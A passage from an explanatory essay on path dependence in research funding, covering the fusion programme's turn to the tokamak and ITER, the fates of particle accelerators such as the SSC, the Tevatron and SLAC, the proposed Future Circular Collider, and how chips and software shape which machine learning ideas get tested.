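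In practice, designers change other things along with size. A tokamak twice as large in every direction has eight times the volume and can carry about twice the current. If its heating also rises eightfold, so that each cubic metre gets as much as before, confinement time is about 1.8 times as long (3.9 for size × 1.9 for current × 0.24 for heating). At the same density, the plasma would also be about 1.8 times as hot. Physicists judge progress by the triple product, which is density × temperature × confinement time, and it would be about 3.2 times as high.

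These predictions are less certain than their decimal places make them look. The physicist whom Alexander quotes added that the inputs depend on one another and that the fit may omit an important variable. "So a scaling law is a guess," he said. When tokamak physicists refitted the scaling law to an enlarged database in 2021, they found that confinement time rose only slightly faster than in proportion to radius, and they predicted a somewhat shorter confinement time for ITER. The designers are also extrapolating a long way, since ITER's plasma will fill 830 cubic metres, compared with about 100 in JET, the large European tokamak in England.

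Even a rough formula for predicting performance can determine which machine gets built. Suppose, as an invented example, that a funder can build one machine and needs a confinement time of at least 3 seconds. Engineers predict 3.6 seconds for a tokamak, with a typical error of 15%. They predict 4 seconds for a stellarator, but with a typical error of 50% because they have fewer stellarators to learn from. If the errors follow a bell curve, the tokamak has about an 87% chance of success and the stellarator about 69%. A cautious funder builds the tokamak, even though the stellarator's predicted confinement time is longer. Data from the new tokamak then reduce the error of the tokamak formula further, while the stellarator's error stays at 50%.

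Cowan's 1991 model describes this trap. It works like Arthur's bonus per adopter, except that the gain is in knowledge rather than price. Stellarator researchers have fitted their own formula, but to fewer machines, whose magnetic shapes differ a good deal from one another.

### How ITER came to absorb the money

ITER began as a diplomatic project. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, suggested that the superpowers cooperate on fusion, and the 1985 Geneva summit endorsed the idea. The historian McCray points out in *A (Con)Fusion of Money and Politics* that fusion suited this purpose partly because its practical uses were so distant that sharing the technology carried little risk.

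Curli (2022) writes in *The Origins of Euratom's Research on Controlled Thermonuclear Fusion* that Europe decided to build JET, a large fusion machine, as much to rescue European integration as for scientific and technological reasons. Critics occasionally complained that big machines took most of the European Community's fusion money and drew attention away from other lines of research, but according to Curli, their objections met political opposition or bureaucratic inertia.

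The US programme narrowed when its budget tightened. Funding for magnetic fusion peaked at about $450 million a year around 1984 and fell to about $360 million by the end of the decade. A government review in 1990 backed ITER and a separate American tokamak that would come close to ignition, but Conn reports that its recommendations would have required more than $700 million a year. Programme leaders kept the goal but cut alternatives to the tokamak, including a reversed-field pinch already under construction at Los Alamos, the largest American project outside the tokamak line. They moved to what Conn calls "an almost singular focus on the tokamak". The Department of Energy then cancelled the separate American tokamak as well.

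Concentrating on the tokamak did not protect American fusion researchers from budget cuts. When Congress set out to reduce spending after the 1994 election, critics could say that researchers had settled on the tokamak too early. Annual fusion funding fell from about $360 million to $240 million over two years. The United States cancelled its next tokamak and left ITER when the design phase ended, though it later rejoined. The TFTR tokamak closed in 1997, by which time the country had spent $8.2 billion on fusion research, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997).

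ITER was originally designed to be about twice its present size. One physicist told Alexander that the larger machine would have reached net energy even if it missed ignition. Governments rejected it as too expensive, and the smaller machine leaves less margin for errors in the scaling formula. They also divided the manufacturing among member countries so that each country's industry would benefit, and staff have struggled with parts that arrive late or do not fit.

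In 2007, ITER was due to start operating in 2016. Managers later moved that date to 2025, with net energy in 2035. Their 2024 schedule puts the start of research in 2034 and the first operation with deuterium and tritium in 2039, and they expected the change to add about €5 billion to the cost. The total cost is hard to state because members supply about 90% of their contributions as components, not cash. Before the 2024 revision, the most often quoted figure was €22 billion.

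### Did the tokamak win, or did its rivals starve?

The argument that the tokamak was chosen for its performance starts from 1968, when its lead was large and owed nothing to concentrated funding. The United States had funded stellarators since 1951 and mirrors since 1952, so both had an early chance. Tokamaks kept improving, and by 1978 one at Princeton had reached about 8,000 electronvolts, eight times the highest temperature the British team measured on T-3. Funders also dropped some approaches because of poor results. Conn says the United States ended its programme on the theta pinch, a fast-pulsed relative of the pinch, in the 1970s because it never produced encouraging data.

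Stellarator results after 1970 offer some support for the view that the tokamak's rivals were underfunded. Princeton gave up stellarators before anyone had good ways to heat a plasma without a current, and before computers could design good coils. Physics Today reported in 1980 that Wendelstein VIIA, a small German stellarator, held its energy for 20 milliseconds when heated by beams of fast particles, compared with 5 milliseconds when heated by a current. Multiplied by density, the longer time was at least five times what tokamaks of similar size achieved. The plasma was only about a tenth as hot as the one in Princeton's tokamak, but that tokamak had ten times the volume, so part of the gap reflected what each programme could afford to build.

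Harold Furth, an American fusion physicist, said around 1990 that improvements in the previous two decades had come from "brute force" and not from advances in theory. If much of the improvement came from size, the approach that got the largest machines would look better than the others whether or not it was better.

Performance explains the choice of the tokamak around 1970, but it explains much less about the early 1990s, when American leaders dropped alternatives because they could not pay for them. MFTF-B, a large mirror machine, cannot be judged on performance because it produced no results to compare. Even so, the mirror is the weakest example of an approach held back by lack of funding, since it had decades of support and its smaller machines leaked plasma. The stellarator is a stronger example, because researchers elsewhere later solved the problems that had held it back.

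### What Wendelstein 7-X and private companies add

Germany kept working on stellarators and began operating Wendelstein 7-X, in Greifswald, in 2015. Its designers used computers to find a magnetic field shape that lets little of the plasma's heat and particles escape, then built 50 irregular superconducting coils to produce it. Measurements have confirmed that the shape reduces one of the main kinds of heat loss, as calculated. In May 2025 the machine held a higher triple product for 43 seconds than large tokamaks had managed in plasmas lasting that long, although its plasma has less than a third of JET's volume.

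That result makes the stellarator a serious candidate, but it does not show that the tokamak was a mistake. Tokamaks have reached much higher triple products in short pulses. JET has produced substantial fusion power from deuterium and tritium, while Wendelstein 7-X does not use tritium. Wendelstein 7-X also took far longer and cost far more to build than planned, so it does not show that a stellarator would have spared the field ITER's troubles.

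Private investors are less bound by ITER's treaty and schedule, so their choices are an independent, if imperfect, check on the preference for tokamaks. The best-funded company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, grew out of MIT and had raised almost $3 billion by the autumn of 2025. It is building a compact tokamak called SPARC with new superconductors that produce a much stronger magnetic field. Stronger fields allow a larger current in a smaller ring, and SPARC's designers estimated its performance with the same scaling formula used for ITER. Investors therefore also paid for the predictability that tokamak data provide.

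But a good deal of money has gone to other designs. Proxima Fusion, founded by people from the institute that built Wendelstein 7-X, is designing stellarators, as are Type One Energy and Thea Energy in the United States. Realta Fusion, a University of Wisconsin spinout, has returned to the magnetic mirror. Helion and TAE Technologies, which have each raised more than a billion dollars, use a ring of plasma that largely contains itself inside a straight chamber. None had produced net electricity by the end of 2025, so the sums raised reflect investors' hopes and don't show which machine works best.

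### The four questions applied to fusion

The early choice was only partly accidental. T-3 might have become a stellarator in 1958 if two theorists had advised differently, but the 1969 evidence for the tokamak was real. The reason the tokamak did better then no longer applies. Heating by current mattered when nobody had another method, but particle beams and radio waves now do most of the heating in large tokamaks. The current has become partly a burden because it causes disruptions. The choice therefore resembles that of the light-water reactor, except that T-3 was already addressing the right problem.

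Leaving the tokamak is easier for a plasma physicist than for a government in ITER. A physicist can move to a stellarator and use most of the same skills, because the heating systems, superconducting magnets, instruments and much of the theory carry over. Shafranov and colleagues describe the tokamak as the icebreaker that opened the way for other magnetic machines. But a government in ITER has companies with contracts for parts that fit no other machine, and testing a reactor-sized alternative would cost any country billions and take many years.

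It is still unclear whether there is a better alternative. Robert Hirsch, who ran the US fusion programme from 1972 to 1976, argues that the tokamak is a commercial dead end. In *Fusion Research* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), he cited a Livermore calculation that ITER's core weighs more than 60 times as much as that of a fission reactor of similar power, and he used weight as a rough guide to cost. He also listed disruptions, magnets that suddenly lose their superconductivity, and radioactive structures that only remote machinery can repair. His view deserves some attention because he was in charge when the programme committed to the tokamak. But most of his objections, except disruptions, would also apply to a large stellarator, and he called for other approaches without showing that any of them would be cheaper. There is therefore a case for a larger trial of stellarators, and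 the 2025 record strengthens it.

Disappointment has moved people and money in some parts of fusion research but not others. Public money for reactor-scale experiments has stayed with ITER through a delay of about two decades, a sign of lock-in. Elsewhere, Germany and Japan built large stellarators while ITER was still being planned or built, the US programme supported a wider range of concepts after its cuts, and private investors have since funded several kinds of machine. The fusion community converged on the tokamak around 1970, and governments later locked themselves into one very large tokamak, ITER. The rest of the field could still change direction because a few funders kept smaller alternatives running, which gave stellarator companies a working machine and trained staff to start from.

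## What happens to particle physicists when an accelerator closes or is not built?

Particle physicists accelerate particles to nearly the speed of light and make them collide, because the energy of a collision can turn into new particles. Heavier particles take more energy to make, and the energy that a ring of magnets can hold depends on its size. For protons the rule is:

energy of each beam in TeV ≈ 0.3 × magnetic field in teslas × bending radius in kilometres

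The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has 8.3-tesla magnets and a bending radius of 2.8 km, which limits each beam to 7 trillion electronvolts (TeV). Only stronger magnets could raise that limit in the existing tunnel, so reaching several times the energy would probably require a new one.

Such a machine ties its users together for longer than most equipment does. European physicists settled on the LHC in 1984 (Riordan, 2016, *A bridge too far*). It began running in 2009, and CERN plans to operate it until 2041. Thousands of people share it, and many have spent years learning to build superconducting magnets or particle detectors, skills that few other fields have much use for. Unlike the scientists in the study of laboratory accidents, who had their own materials, collider physicists cannot take any of the collider with them to another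 job.

The host laboratory has even more at stake, because its budget and staff depend on a machine that will one day be obsolete. It needs a successor or other work. The end of an accelerator can affect the laboratory, the profession and the research question differently. The laboratory may survive by doing other science, its physicists may find work elsewhere, and another laboratory may answer the question the machine was meant to answer.

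### The Super Collider's money, tunnel and staff

The United States planned the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) in the 1980s to win back the lead in particle physics from Europe. Its 87 km ring beneath Texas would have collided protons at 40 TeV, nearly three times the LHC's design energy of 14 TeV. American physicists gave up a smaller machine to win support for it. According to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994), President Reagan's science adviser offered to support the SSC if the government's physics advisers recommended cancelling Isabelle, a collider already under construction at Brookhaven. The advisers accepted unanimously. Riordan, a historian of the project, wrote that the physicists had chosen to "bet the company" on one machine.

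The estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to at least $11 billion in 1993, and attempts to find foreign partners failed. Some prominent physicists opposed the project because they feared it would harm other research. Congress cancelled it in October 1993. By then the federal government had spent $1.6 billion and Texas $409 million, and contractors had finished about 23 km of tunnel. Congress then set aside $640 million to shut the project down, almost a third of what the two governments had already spent.

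The SSC laboratory employed about 2,100 people and sent termination notices to nearly all of them within three months. John Peoples, the director of Fermilab near Chicago, took charge of the closure and planned to hire 18 of the SSC's 150 high-energy physicists. The last of its 190 physicists with doctorates left in June 1995, according to Physics Today's *Waxahachie Site Finds No Takers as SSC Physicists Move On* (1995). One became a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and another joined a consulting firm and worked for an investment company. In October 1994, a year after the cancellation, *Science* magazine estimated that about half the physicists had found work outside physics, though some of them would have left the field anyway.

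Physicists with permanent posts elsewhere lost much less. Most Harvard professors who had worked on the SSC could turn to other projects, but Harvard had to lay off two engineers, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Supercollider's Cancellation Changes Physicists' Lives*. Many of the SSC's leading designers had already gone back to tenured jobs instead of moving to Texas. Two dozen Russian physicists who had moved there were among the worst placed because they had little research to return to, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Working on SSC Face a Dim Future*.

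Attempts to reuse the site also went badly. An expert panel told Texas that as few as 100 well-chosen scientists and engineers could keep the facilities usable for $20–30 million a year. The Department of Energy reviewed nine proposals for reuse but had no money to offer. Texas then refused to pay the running costs of a planned cancer treatment centre. About $2 million of furniture, office equipment and portable buildings went to a school science programme.

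### Why the LHC survived and the Super Collider did not

Research on the question continued because Europe was pursuing it too. CERN's governing council approved the LHC 14 months after Congress cancelled the SSC (Canelli, 2026, *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*). The United States eventually contributed about half a billion dollars to the LHC. In 2012 physicists there discovered the Higgs boson, the particle that both machines were designed to find. The particle is evidence of a field that gives other fundamental particles their mass.

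Canelli, a particle physicist who wants CERN to build another large collider, attributes the different outcomes of the LHC and the SSC to Europe's willingness to see its project through. CERN did make a large sacrifice, cutting about 800 permanent staff during construction. Riordan's account is more useful because he explains where that willingness came from. CERN put the LHC in a tunnel it had already dug for an earlier collider, and its experienced engineers had worked together for years. Its council works mostly by consensus, while the SSC needed Congress's approval every year. Riordan and his co-authors estimate that building the SSC in Texas instead of beside Fermilab would have added about $2 billion to its cost. Official estimates were between $495 million and $1.03 billion, but they left out the value of Fermilab's staff.

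These advantages are a form of increasing returns, because each machine CERN built made the next one cheaper to build there than anywhere else. Riordan thinks a more modest American collider at Fermilab would probably have survived, and would have found the Higgs boson long before 2012. Nobody can test that claim, and he made it after learning how light the particle was.

### The Tevatron and the turn to neutrinos

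Fermilab's collider, the Tevatron, ran at up to about 2 TeV, and physicists there discovered the top quark in 1995. It was no longer the leading machine once the LHC started colliding protons at 7 TeV in 2010. Advisers still recommended running it for three more years, because it could look for a light Higgs boson in a different way from the LHC. The Department of Energy did not find the extra money, about $35 million a year, and Fermilab switched the Tevatron off on 30 September 2011.

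Unlike the SSC's staff, Fermilab's physicists had other experiments to move to. Many already belonged to an LHC experiment, and Fermilab is the main American centre for one of the largest. The laboratory was also sending a beam of neutrinos, very light particles that pass through almost everything, to a detector in Minnesota. The smaller accelerators that had fed the Tevatron could keep making neutrinos. Fermilab is now building a stronger beam for DUNE, an experiment with a detector deep underground in South Dakota. CERN also contributes to DUNE, so some European physicists have joined the same line of research.

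The Tevatron's closure did less harm than the SSC's cancellation because a better machine was already running, the Tevatron's physicists could use it, and the host laboratory had begun another programme while the old one was still producing worthwhile results. The Tevatron's data also remained useful, and one of its teams published a new measurement of the W boson's mass in 2022. But the United States no longer ran the world's highest-energy collider, as it had for decades.

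### How SLAC became an X-ray laboratory

SLAC, the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center in California, survived by changing its science. Electrons give off X-rays when magnets bend their path. This is a problem for particle physicists because it drains energy from the beam, and doubling the beam's energy in the same ring makes the loss per turn 16 times as large. But the X-rays are useful to chemists and biologists for seeing how atoms are arranged.

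In 1972 a few Stanford researchers set out to use the X-rays from one of SLAC's electron rings. Hallonsten (2015), in *The Parasites*, describes the work as entirely peripheral to the laboratory's mission for two decades. The X-ray researchers had to avoid interfering with particle physics, and SLAC sometimes suspended their experiments, according to *Study of SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory explores the state of "Big Science"* (2015). Even so, demand from other fields grew. By 2015 the X-ray facility had 33 experimental stations and more than 1,500 users a year.

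SLAC moved from particle physics to X-ray work slowly. It gave the ring entirely to X-ray work in 1992 but ran other colliders for particle physics until 2008, according to *The reinvention of the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, 1992–2012* (Heinze and Hallonsten, 2017). In 2009 it started an X-ray laser that uses part of its original linear accelerator. Planners expected the laser's pulses to have a peak brightness ten billion times that of earlier ring-based sources, according to *Accelerator labs regroup as photon science surges* in Physics Today. *From particle physics to photon science* (Hallonsten and Heinze, 2013) compares SLAC with DESY, an accelerator laboratory in Hamburg that followed a similar path.

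SLAC's accelerator could be used for both particle physics and X-ray research, and the laboratory had more than 30 years to move from one to the other. Few accelerators can be reused this way. A proton is so much heavier than an electron that, at the same energy and on the same curve, it radiates about ten trillion times less. Neither Fermilab nor the SSC could therefore have become an X-ray laboratory by reusing its proton ring.

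Converting to X-ray research also protected the laboratories better than their particle physicists. Particle physicists feared that their field would suffer when SLAC and DESY made this change, and most users of the new machines came from other sciences. SLAC continued some fundamental physics, in cosmology and the study of particles from space, but physicists there could no longer run a collider experiment on site.

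The American cases suggest that laboratories are safest when they already have a second use for their accelerators and staff, and that physicists are safest when they have permanent jobs or places in an experiment elsewhere. The search for the Higgs boson survived the SSC's cancellation only because a second laboratory was planning a collider. Particle physics may soon lack that protection, since CERN now runs the only collider that can make Higgs bosons.

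### The plan for a 91-kilometre collider

CERN wants to follow the LHC with the Future Circular Collider (FCC), in a circular tunnel about 91 km long beneath the Swiss–French border. The first machine, FCC-ee, would collide electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts. A proton collider could replace it later and reach far higher energies.

*The 2026 Update of the European Strategy for Particle Physics* (2026) recommends FCC-ee as the preferred next collider. The CERN Council adopted the recommendation unanimously on 22 May 2026 but committed no money. It aims to decide on construction by 2028. If it approves, excavation could start around 2033 and collisions by 2046, according to Swissinfo's *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*. The electron–positron programme would last 15 years, so a student who starts a doctorate in 2026 at 25 would be 45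 when it began and 60 when it ended.

The collider's first stage would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs, or $19 billion. CERN expects its member states to pay half. Its director-general, Mark Thomson, hopes for about 2.7 billion francs from the European Union, and private donors have promised €860 million. That would leave a gap of roughly 4 billion francs. Germany, CERN's largest contributor, supports the collider in principle but objects to funding it from the EU's long-term budget. In late October 2026, WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) still reported difficult negotiations ahead over a price of about €16 billion.

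The Council's first fallback is a smaller version of the same collider, with two detectors instead of four, less power and no study of the top quark. It would save about 2.25 billion francs, or about 15% of the cost. That would cover little more than half the present gap, even if the EU paid everything Thomson hopes for.

China had planned a rival collider of about 100 km but has put off a decision until 2030 and expressed interest in joining the FCC, according to Swissinfo. Fabiola Gianotti, who led CERN until January 2026, said the Chinese machine could have started earlier than the European one. The delay helps CERN's case to funders and also makes it less likely that another country will have a collider under way if Europe decides against the FCC.

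### What precise measurements could reveal

FCC-ee's main scientific purpose is to measure the Higgs boson much more precisely than the LHC can. The LHC collides protons, which are bundles of smaller particles, so nobody knows exactly how much energy went into each collision. FCC-ee would collide electrons and positrons, which have no known parts, so physicists would know the energy of each collision very closely.

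An electron and a positron that collide with a total energy of 240 GeV can produce a Higgs boson and a Z boson, another heavy particle. If the detector measures the Z's energy as 104.8 GeV, the Higgs must have the other 135.2 GeV. The two fly apart with equal momentum, 51.6 in the same units, so the mass of the Higgs is √(135.2² − 51.6²), or about 125 GeV. Physicists can identify a Higgs boson this way from the Z alone, even if the Higgs decays into something no detector can see.

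Precision matters because particles too heavy for a collider to make can still slightly change how the Higgs boson behaves. As a rule of thumb, an unknown particle with a mass of M TeV changes that behavior by about (0.25 ÷ M)², which is about 6% at 1 TeV and 0.25% at 5 TeV. According to CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026), FCC-ee would produce about 2.7 million Higgs bosons. A little over half should decay into bottom quarks. Counting 1.5 million such decays has a random error of about 0.08%, although missed decays and background would make the real measurement less exact. FCC-ee could therefore detect effects that are out of reach today, if they exist.

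Supporters also argue that many accelerator builders could move from the LHC to FCC-ee, because the LHC's final phase should end in 2041 and the first FCC-ee beams would follow five to seven years later. Maurizio Pierini, a physicist at CERN, told Swissinfo that the project would put the laboratory on a path to a secure future "for 100 years". Maria Spiropulu of the California Institute of Technology said that proposing a different option just to save money would risk "shrinking the field".

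When the SSC closed, its trained workforce scattered in less than two years, so the worry about losing skills is reasonable. But spending $19 billion to keep a workforce together makes sense only if the work itself is worth that much. Pierini's argument is about the laboratory and Spiropulu's is about the profession, and neither bears on whether the collider is the best way to answer an important question.

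### What the critics say

Critics, including the theoretical physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, point out that nobody has a firm prediction of new particles for the FCC to find. The LHC, by contrast, was bound to find something. Without a Higgs boson or something that did the same job, the Standard Model, the established theory of particles, gave probabilities above 100% for some collisions at energies of around 1 TeV, which the LHC could explore. The discovery of the Higgs boson removed the contradiction. The LHC has since found no elementary particle outside the Standard Model.

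Supporters of the proposed FCC-ee collider reply that the Standard Model does not explain dark matter or why the universe contains far more matter than antimatter. Both gaps are real, but physicists cannot infer from either one what collision energy they need. FCC-ee would certainly deliver better measurements but might not make a discovery, and governments should judge its price on that basis.

The second objection concerns smaller experiments. The 2026 strategy calls European work on neutrinos and dark matter essential, and it asks CERN to continue its present support for research outside its accelerators. But it supports additional work of that kind at CERN only if the laboratory has enough resources for its primary mission. CERN cut staff while it was building the LHC, which shows that a large collider can take resources from the rest of the laboratory even when the project succeeds.

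Cancelling the FCC would not necessarily help the smaller experiments. The physicist Steven Weinberg, who lobbied for the SSC, thought many members of Congress had wanted a symbolic budget cut, a motive that gave them no reason to pass the savings to other physics. According to a discussion reported by the American Physical Society, physicists worried about their own funding also influenced the vote. Whether smaller experiments gain depends on whether the funder has promised them the money beforehand.

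Funders face this problem well beyond particle physics. According to the OECD's *Very Large Research Infrastructures* (2023), many funders have nearly reached the limit of what they can support, yet still decide case by case. The OECD recommends that countries consider all their facilities together and treat each one as a long-term commitment. Such a commitment would have protected the SSC from annual votes, but it can also keep a government in a failing project, as the long delays at ITER show. Comparing facilities across the whole portfolio is therefore more useful before signing than afterwards, when most of the money is already tied up.

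### Is particle physics locked in to colliders?

Physicists had scientific reasons for choosing colliders early on. Colliders found the top quark and the Higgs boson, and they remain the only way to study the Higgs boson directly. Physicists built the LHC partly because it was certain to find something at its energies. That reason no longer applies, and precise measurement has replaced it as a reason to build colliders. CERN's central position owes more to path dependence than the choice of colliders does, because its existing tunnels and staff made each new machine cheaper to build there.

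Physicists can leave, but often only by giving up physics. About half of the SSC's physicists found other work within a year, and skills in computing and data analysis are in demand elsewhere. Switching to neutrino research is easier, provided a laboratory has already built a beam and formed a team, as Fermilab had. It would be much harder for CERN itself to change course because nearly everything it owns serves accelerators.

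No one has shown that a better alternative exists. The strategy compared four other kinds of collider. The 550 GeV version of CLIC, which would accelerate electrons and positrons along a straight tunnel, would cost about 60% as much as FCC-ee, but it would make fewer collisions at low energies and measure fewer things well. Two smaller projects would reuse the LHC's tunnel at much lower cost, but the strategy group did not consider either worthy of being CERN's flagship on its own. However, the Council had asked for a plan centred on "a next collider at CERN", so the group had no reason to ask whether the same money would do more elsewhere in physics. Thomson's claim of "an absolute, clear consensus" among particle physicists is also weaker evidence because people who preferred other questions had often already moved to other fields.

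The record on whether disappointing results move people and money differs by country. SLAC and DESY moved to X-rays and Fermilab to neutrinos, mainly because of money, competition from better machines and demand from other sciences. At CERN, the lack of new particles has not reduced support for a larger collider. That could be lock-in, or physicists may think the Higgs boson deserves closer study whether or not anything else turns up. A decision against the FCC in 2028 would help show which explanation is right, but CERN has not prepared well for that outcome. Its strategy ranks none of the alternatives except the reduced FCC-ee, on the grounds that the best replacement would depend on why the first choice had failed. The most likely reason is lack of money, and CERN could rank the cheaper machines now in case that happens.

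## How do chips and software decide which machine learning ideas get tried?

Machine learning researchers can rent chips by the hour from several companies, and much of their software is free, so they do not all depend on one machine as collider physicists do. But those chips and that software suit some calculations far better than others, and ideas that need the others can be slow and expensive to test. Sara Hooker, then at Google Brain, named this problem in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

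### Why neural networks had to wait

Hooker's main example is the neural network, which now underlies almost all of AI. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and adds up the results. Training changes the weights until the output is right, and the standard method, backpropagation, works out how much each weight contributed to the error. Hooker dates backpropagation to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 researchers had combined it with convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns in every part of an image. Yet by her account the field took about three more decades to accept deep networks, which have many layers, as a promising direction.

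She mostly blames the computers. Passing a signal from one layer of 1,000 units to another of the same size takes a million multiplications, together called a matrix multiplication. None of these depends on the result of another, so a machine could do them all at once. Ordinary processors of that era did only a few at once and spent much of their time fetching numbers from memory.

Several groups built special machines for AI in the 1980s and 1990s. Most of the finished machines, including the Connection Machine of 1985, suited the logic programs then in fashion. A few later chips suited neural networks, but they had no mass market to pay for improved versions. Video games eventually created a mass market for graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at the same time. In the 2000s, researchers began training neural networks on them. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000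 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Software held neural networks back too. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, which handle logical rules well but are poorly suited to neural networks. Many neural network researchers had to write their programs in lower-level languages such as C++.

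Hooker makes a good case that unsuitable computers delayed neural networks, but deep networks also needed large collections of labelled images, which became available only in the late 2000s. Her history contains some evidence against lasting lock-in. Logic-based AI had better programming languages, most of the specialised machines and most of the researchers, yet neural networks displaced it once cheap GPUs arrived.

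### How a good idea comes to look bad

According to Hooker, developing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years. A chip pays for itself only if customers keep needing it for more than three years, so designers build for calculations they expect to remain popular, above all matrix multiplication.

Engineers write kernels, the low-level routines that carry out one common operation on one kind of chip. A good kernel splits the work among thousands of arithmetic units and moves each number into fast memory just before a unit uses it, while a poor one leaves most of the chip idle. Writing good kernels takes skill and time, so specialists concentrate on a few operations that many people use.

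Researchers rarely see the kernels because they write their models in a framework, a software library such as PyTorch, which calls the right kernel for each operation. One line of code can run close to the chip's top speed. If no kernel fits, someone has to write a new one, often at "high engineering cost and performance penalty", in the words of *The Next 700 Accelerated Layers*, a proposal for generating kernels automatically.

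If a lab allows 100 hours of computing for each idea and a standard model takes one hour to train, the lab can test 100 versions of it. A new method needs only half as much arithmetic, but without a good kernel each operation takes eight times as long, so a run lasts four hours and the lab can test only 25 versions. The new method then looks slower, and probably less accurate too, because the lab could not tune it properly. With an equally good kernel, a run would take half an hour and the lab could test 200 versions. These figures are illustrative, but an eightfold gap is realistic, as the next example shows.

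The lab could pay for a kernel, but it would pay alone, while thousands of users share the cost of the standard ones. Nobody writes the kernel because few people use the method, and the method stays little used because it has no kernel. This is another example of Arthur's bonus per adopter, where the shared tool is a kernel that works for only one approach.

### The trouble with capsule networks

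Paul Barham and Michael Isard, two Google researchers, ran into this problem while working on capsule networks, a new design for recognising images. An ordinary convolutional network handles rotated objects poorly and keeps little track of how an object's parts fit together. A capsule network represents each part with a small group of numbers that can record its position and angle. It then uses each part to predict what the whole object is, and gives more weight to the predictions that agree. This takes many small matrix multiplications instead of the few large ones a standard network needs.

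In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), Barham and Isard reported that capsule operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on the GPUs and other AI chips that nearly all researchers use. The obvious remedy was a compiler, which turns a mathematical description into code for the chip. But when they tested one on an ordinary convolution, an hour's search produced code that ran about eight times slower than it should have. In another test, a compiler took about 17 minutes to produce a kernel that beat a hand-tuned one, but a whole model needs many kernels.

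The fastest option Barham and Isard found was to build the capsule operations out of standard ones that already had good kernels. This meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times as much data as the calculation needed. They called the sudden loss of speed outside the popular operations a "performance cliff".

Each kernel requires its data in a particular order in memory, so a researcher who wants a different order has to keep converting between the two. Barham and Isard gave the example of letting programmers refer to a dimension of their data by name, such as "height", instead of by position. That would make code easier to read and reuse, but the kernels underneath require fixed positions. Language designers therefore have little reason to offer named dimensions, and kernel developers have little reason to support them.

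The example shows that researchers could not easily find out whether capsule networks were a good idea. Hooker takes no position on whether they were, and she admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

### What broke when code moved between chips

A researcher whose idea runs badly on one chip might try another. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) measured how well that worked with the three main frameworks, PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow and JAX. They chose more than 60 functions from each framework, some because they were the most popular and others at random from every level of popularity. They then ran the framework's own tests for each function on an Nvidia GPU and on a TPU, Google's AI chip.

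| Framework | Failed fully or partly on the GPU | Failed fully or partly on the TPU | Slower on the TPU, among functions that worked on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

PyTorch ran worst on the TPU. Of the 43 PyTorch functions that ran on both chips, 35 were more than ten times slower on the TPU. Even among the 20 most used PyTorch functions, 46% failed there, often because nobody had written a kernel for the operation or for the type of number it used.

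The slowdowns varied widely. PyTorch's sorting function took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long. Its standard convolution took 46 milliseconds on the GPU and 67 on the TPU, less than one and a half times as long. This fits the hardware lottery, because convolution is central to neural networks and sorting is not. But the difference could also come from compilation. A TPU has to compile a program before running it, and this large fixed delay matters much more in a very short test than in a long one. Mince and colleagues acknowledge that their short tests differ from real training, which can run for days. The failures are therefore better evidence of the hardware lottery than the slowdowns are.

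Hooker co-wrote the study, so it is not an independent test of her theory. JAX was also an exception. Google designed it with TPUs in mind, and it worked almost equally well on both GPUs and TPUs. PyTorch's poor portability was therefore a result of where engineers had put their effort, and more effort could improve it.

### How portable the software has become since

The 2023 figures are out of date because they describe old software, including a 2022 version of PyTorch. In 2025, Google began working with Meta on a new way to run PyTorch on TPUs. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Voznesensky and colleagues, 2026) reports that programmers using the earlier link between the two had to rewrite parts of their code, and that compiling often took a long time. It reports that with the new link, moving a model can take a change of a line or two. Basile and colleagues ran the 5,000 most downloaded models from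 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, without adapting them.

Meta has made similar progress with its own AI chip, MTIA. Its engineers used Triton, a language for writing kernels that is much simpler than Nvidia's own. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) reports that their software generated working kernels for about 94.5% of all the combinations of operation and data that appeared in ten of the company's models. A smaller project, *Meganeura* (2026), uses standard graphics software that works on many makes of GPU. It was tested on five kinds of model and matched PyTorch's speed on AMD chips.

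These results are a great improvement, but they cover the most downloaded models and a company's own models, which are by definition mainstream. Mince and colleagues deliberately tested individual functions instead, because popular programs show little about the operations that a future idea might need. A chip could run all 5,000 popular models well and still be poorly suited to trying something new.

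Basile and colleagues explain that a TPU reaches its top speed only on large blocks of data, whereas a GPU can run many small kernels side by side. The many small matrices of a capsule network would probably still suit a TPU badly. TPUs also multiply matrices in a low-precision number format. This is accurate enough for nearly all neural networks, but a method that needs ordinary 32-bit precision takes about six times as much computing for the same multiplication.

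Engineers still write many of the kernels by hand. Google's library of TPU kernels includes several recent variants of attention, the operation language models use to relate each word to the words before it. Basile and colleagues say that the library will keep growing to support the latest open models. New operations do get kernels, but mostly after they have become popular on other hardware. On many chips, work that lacks a kernel goes back to an ordinary processor, and the survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) warns that this fallback can account for most of the running time.

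### Did the better approach win anyway?

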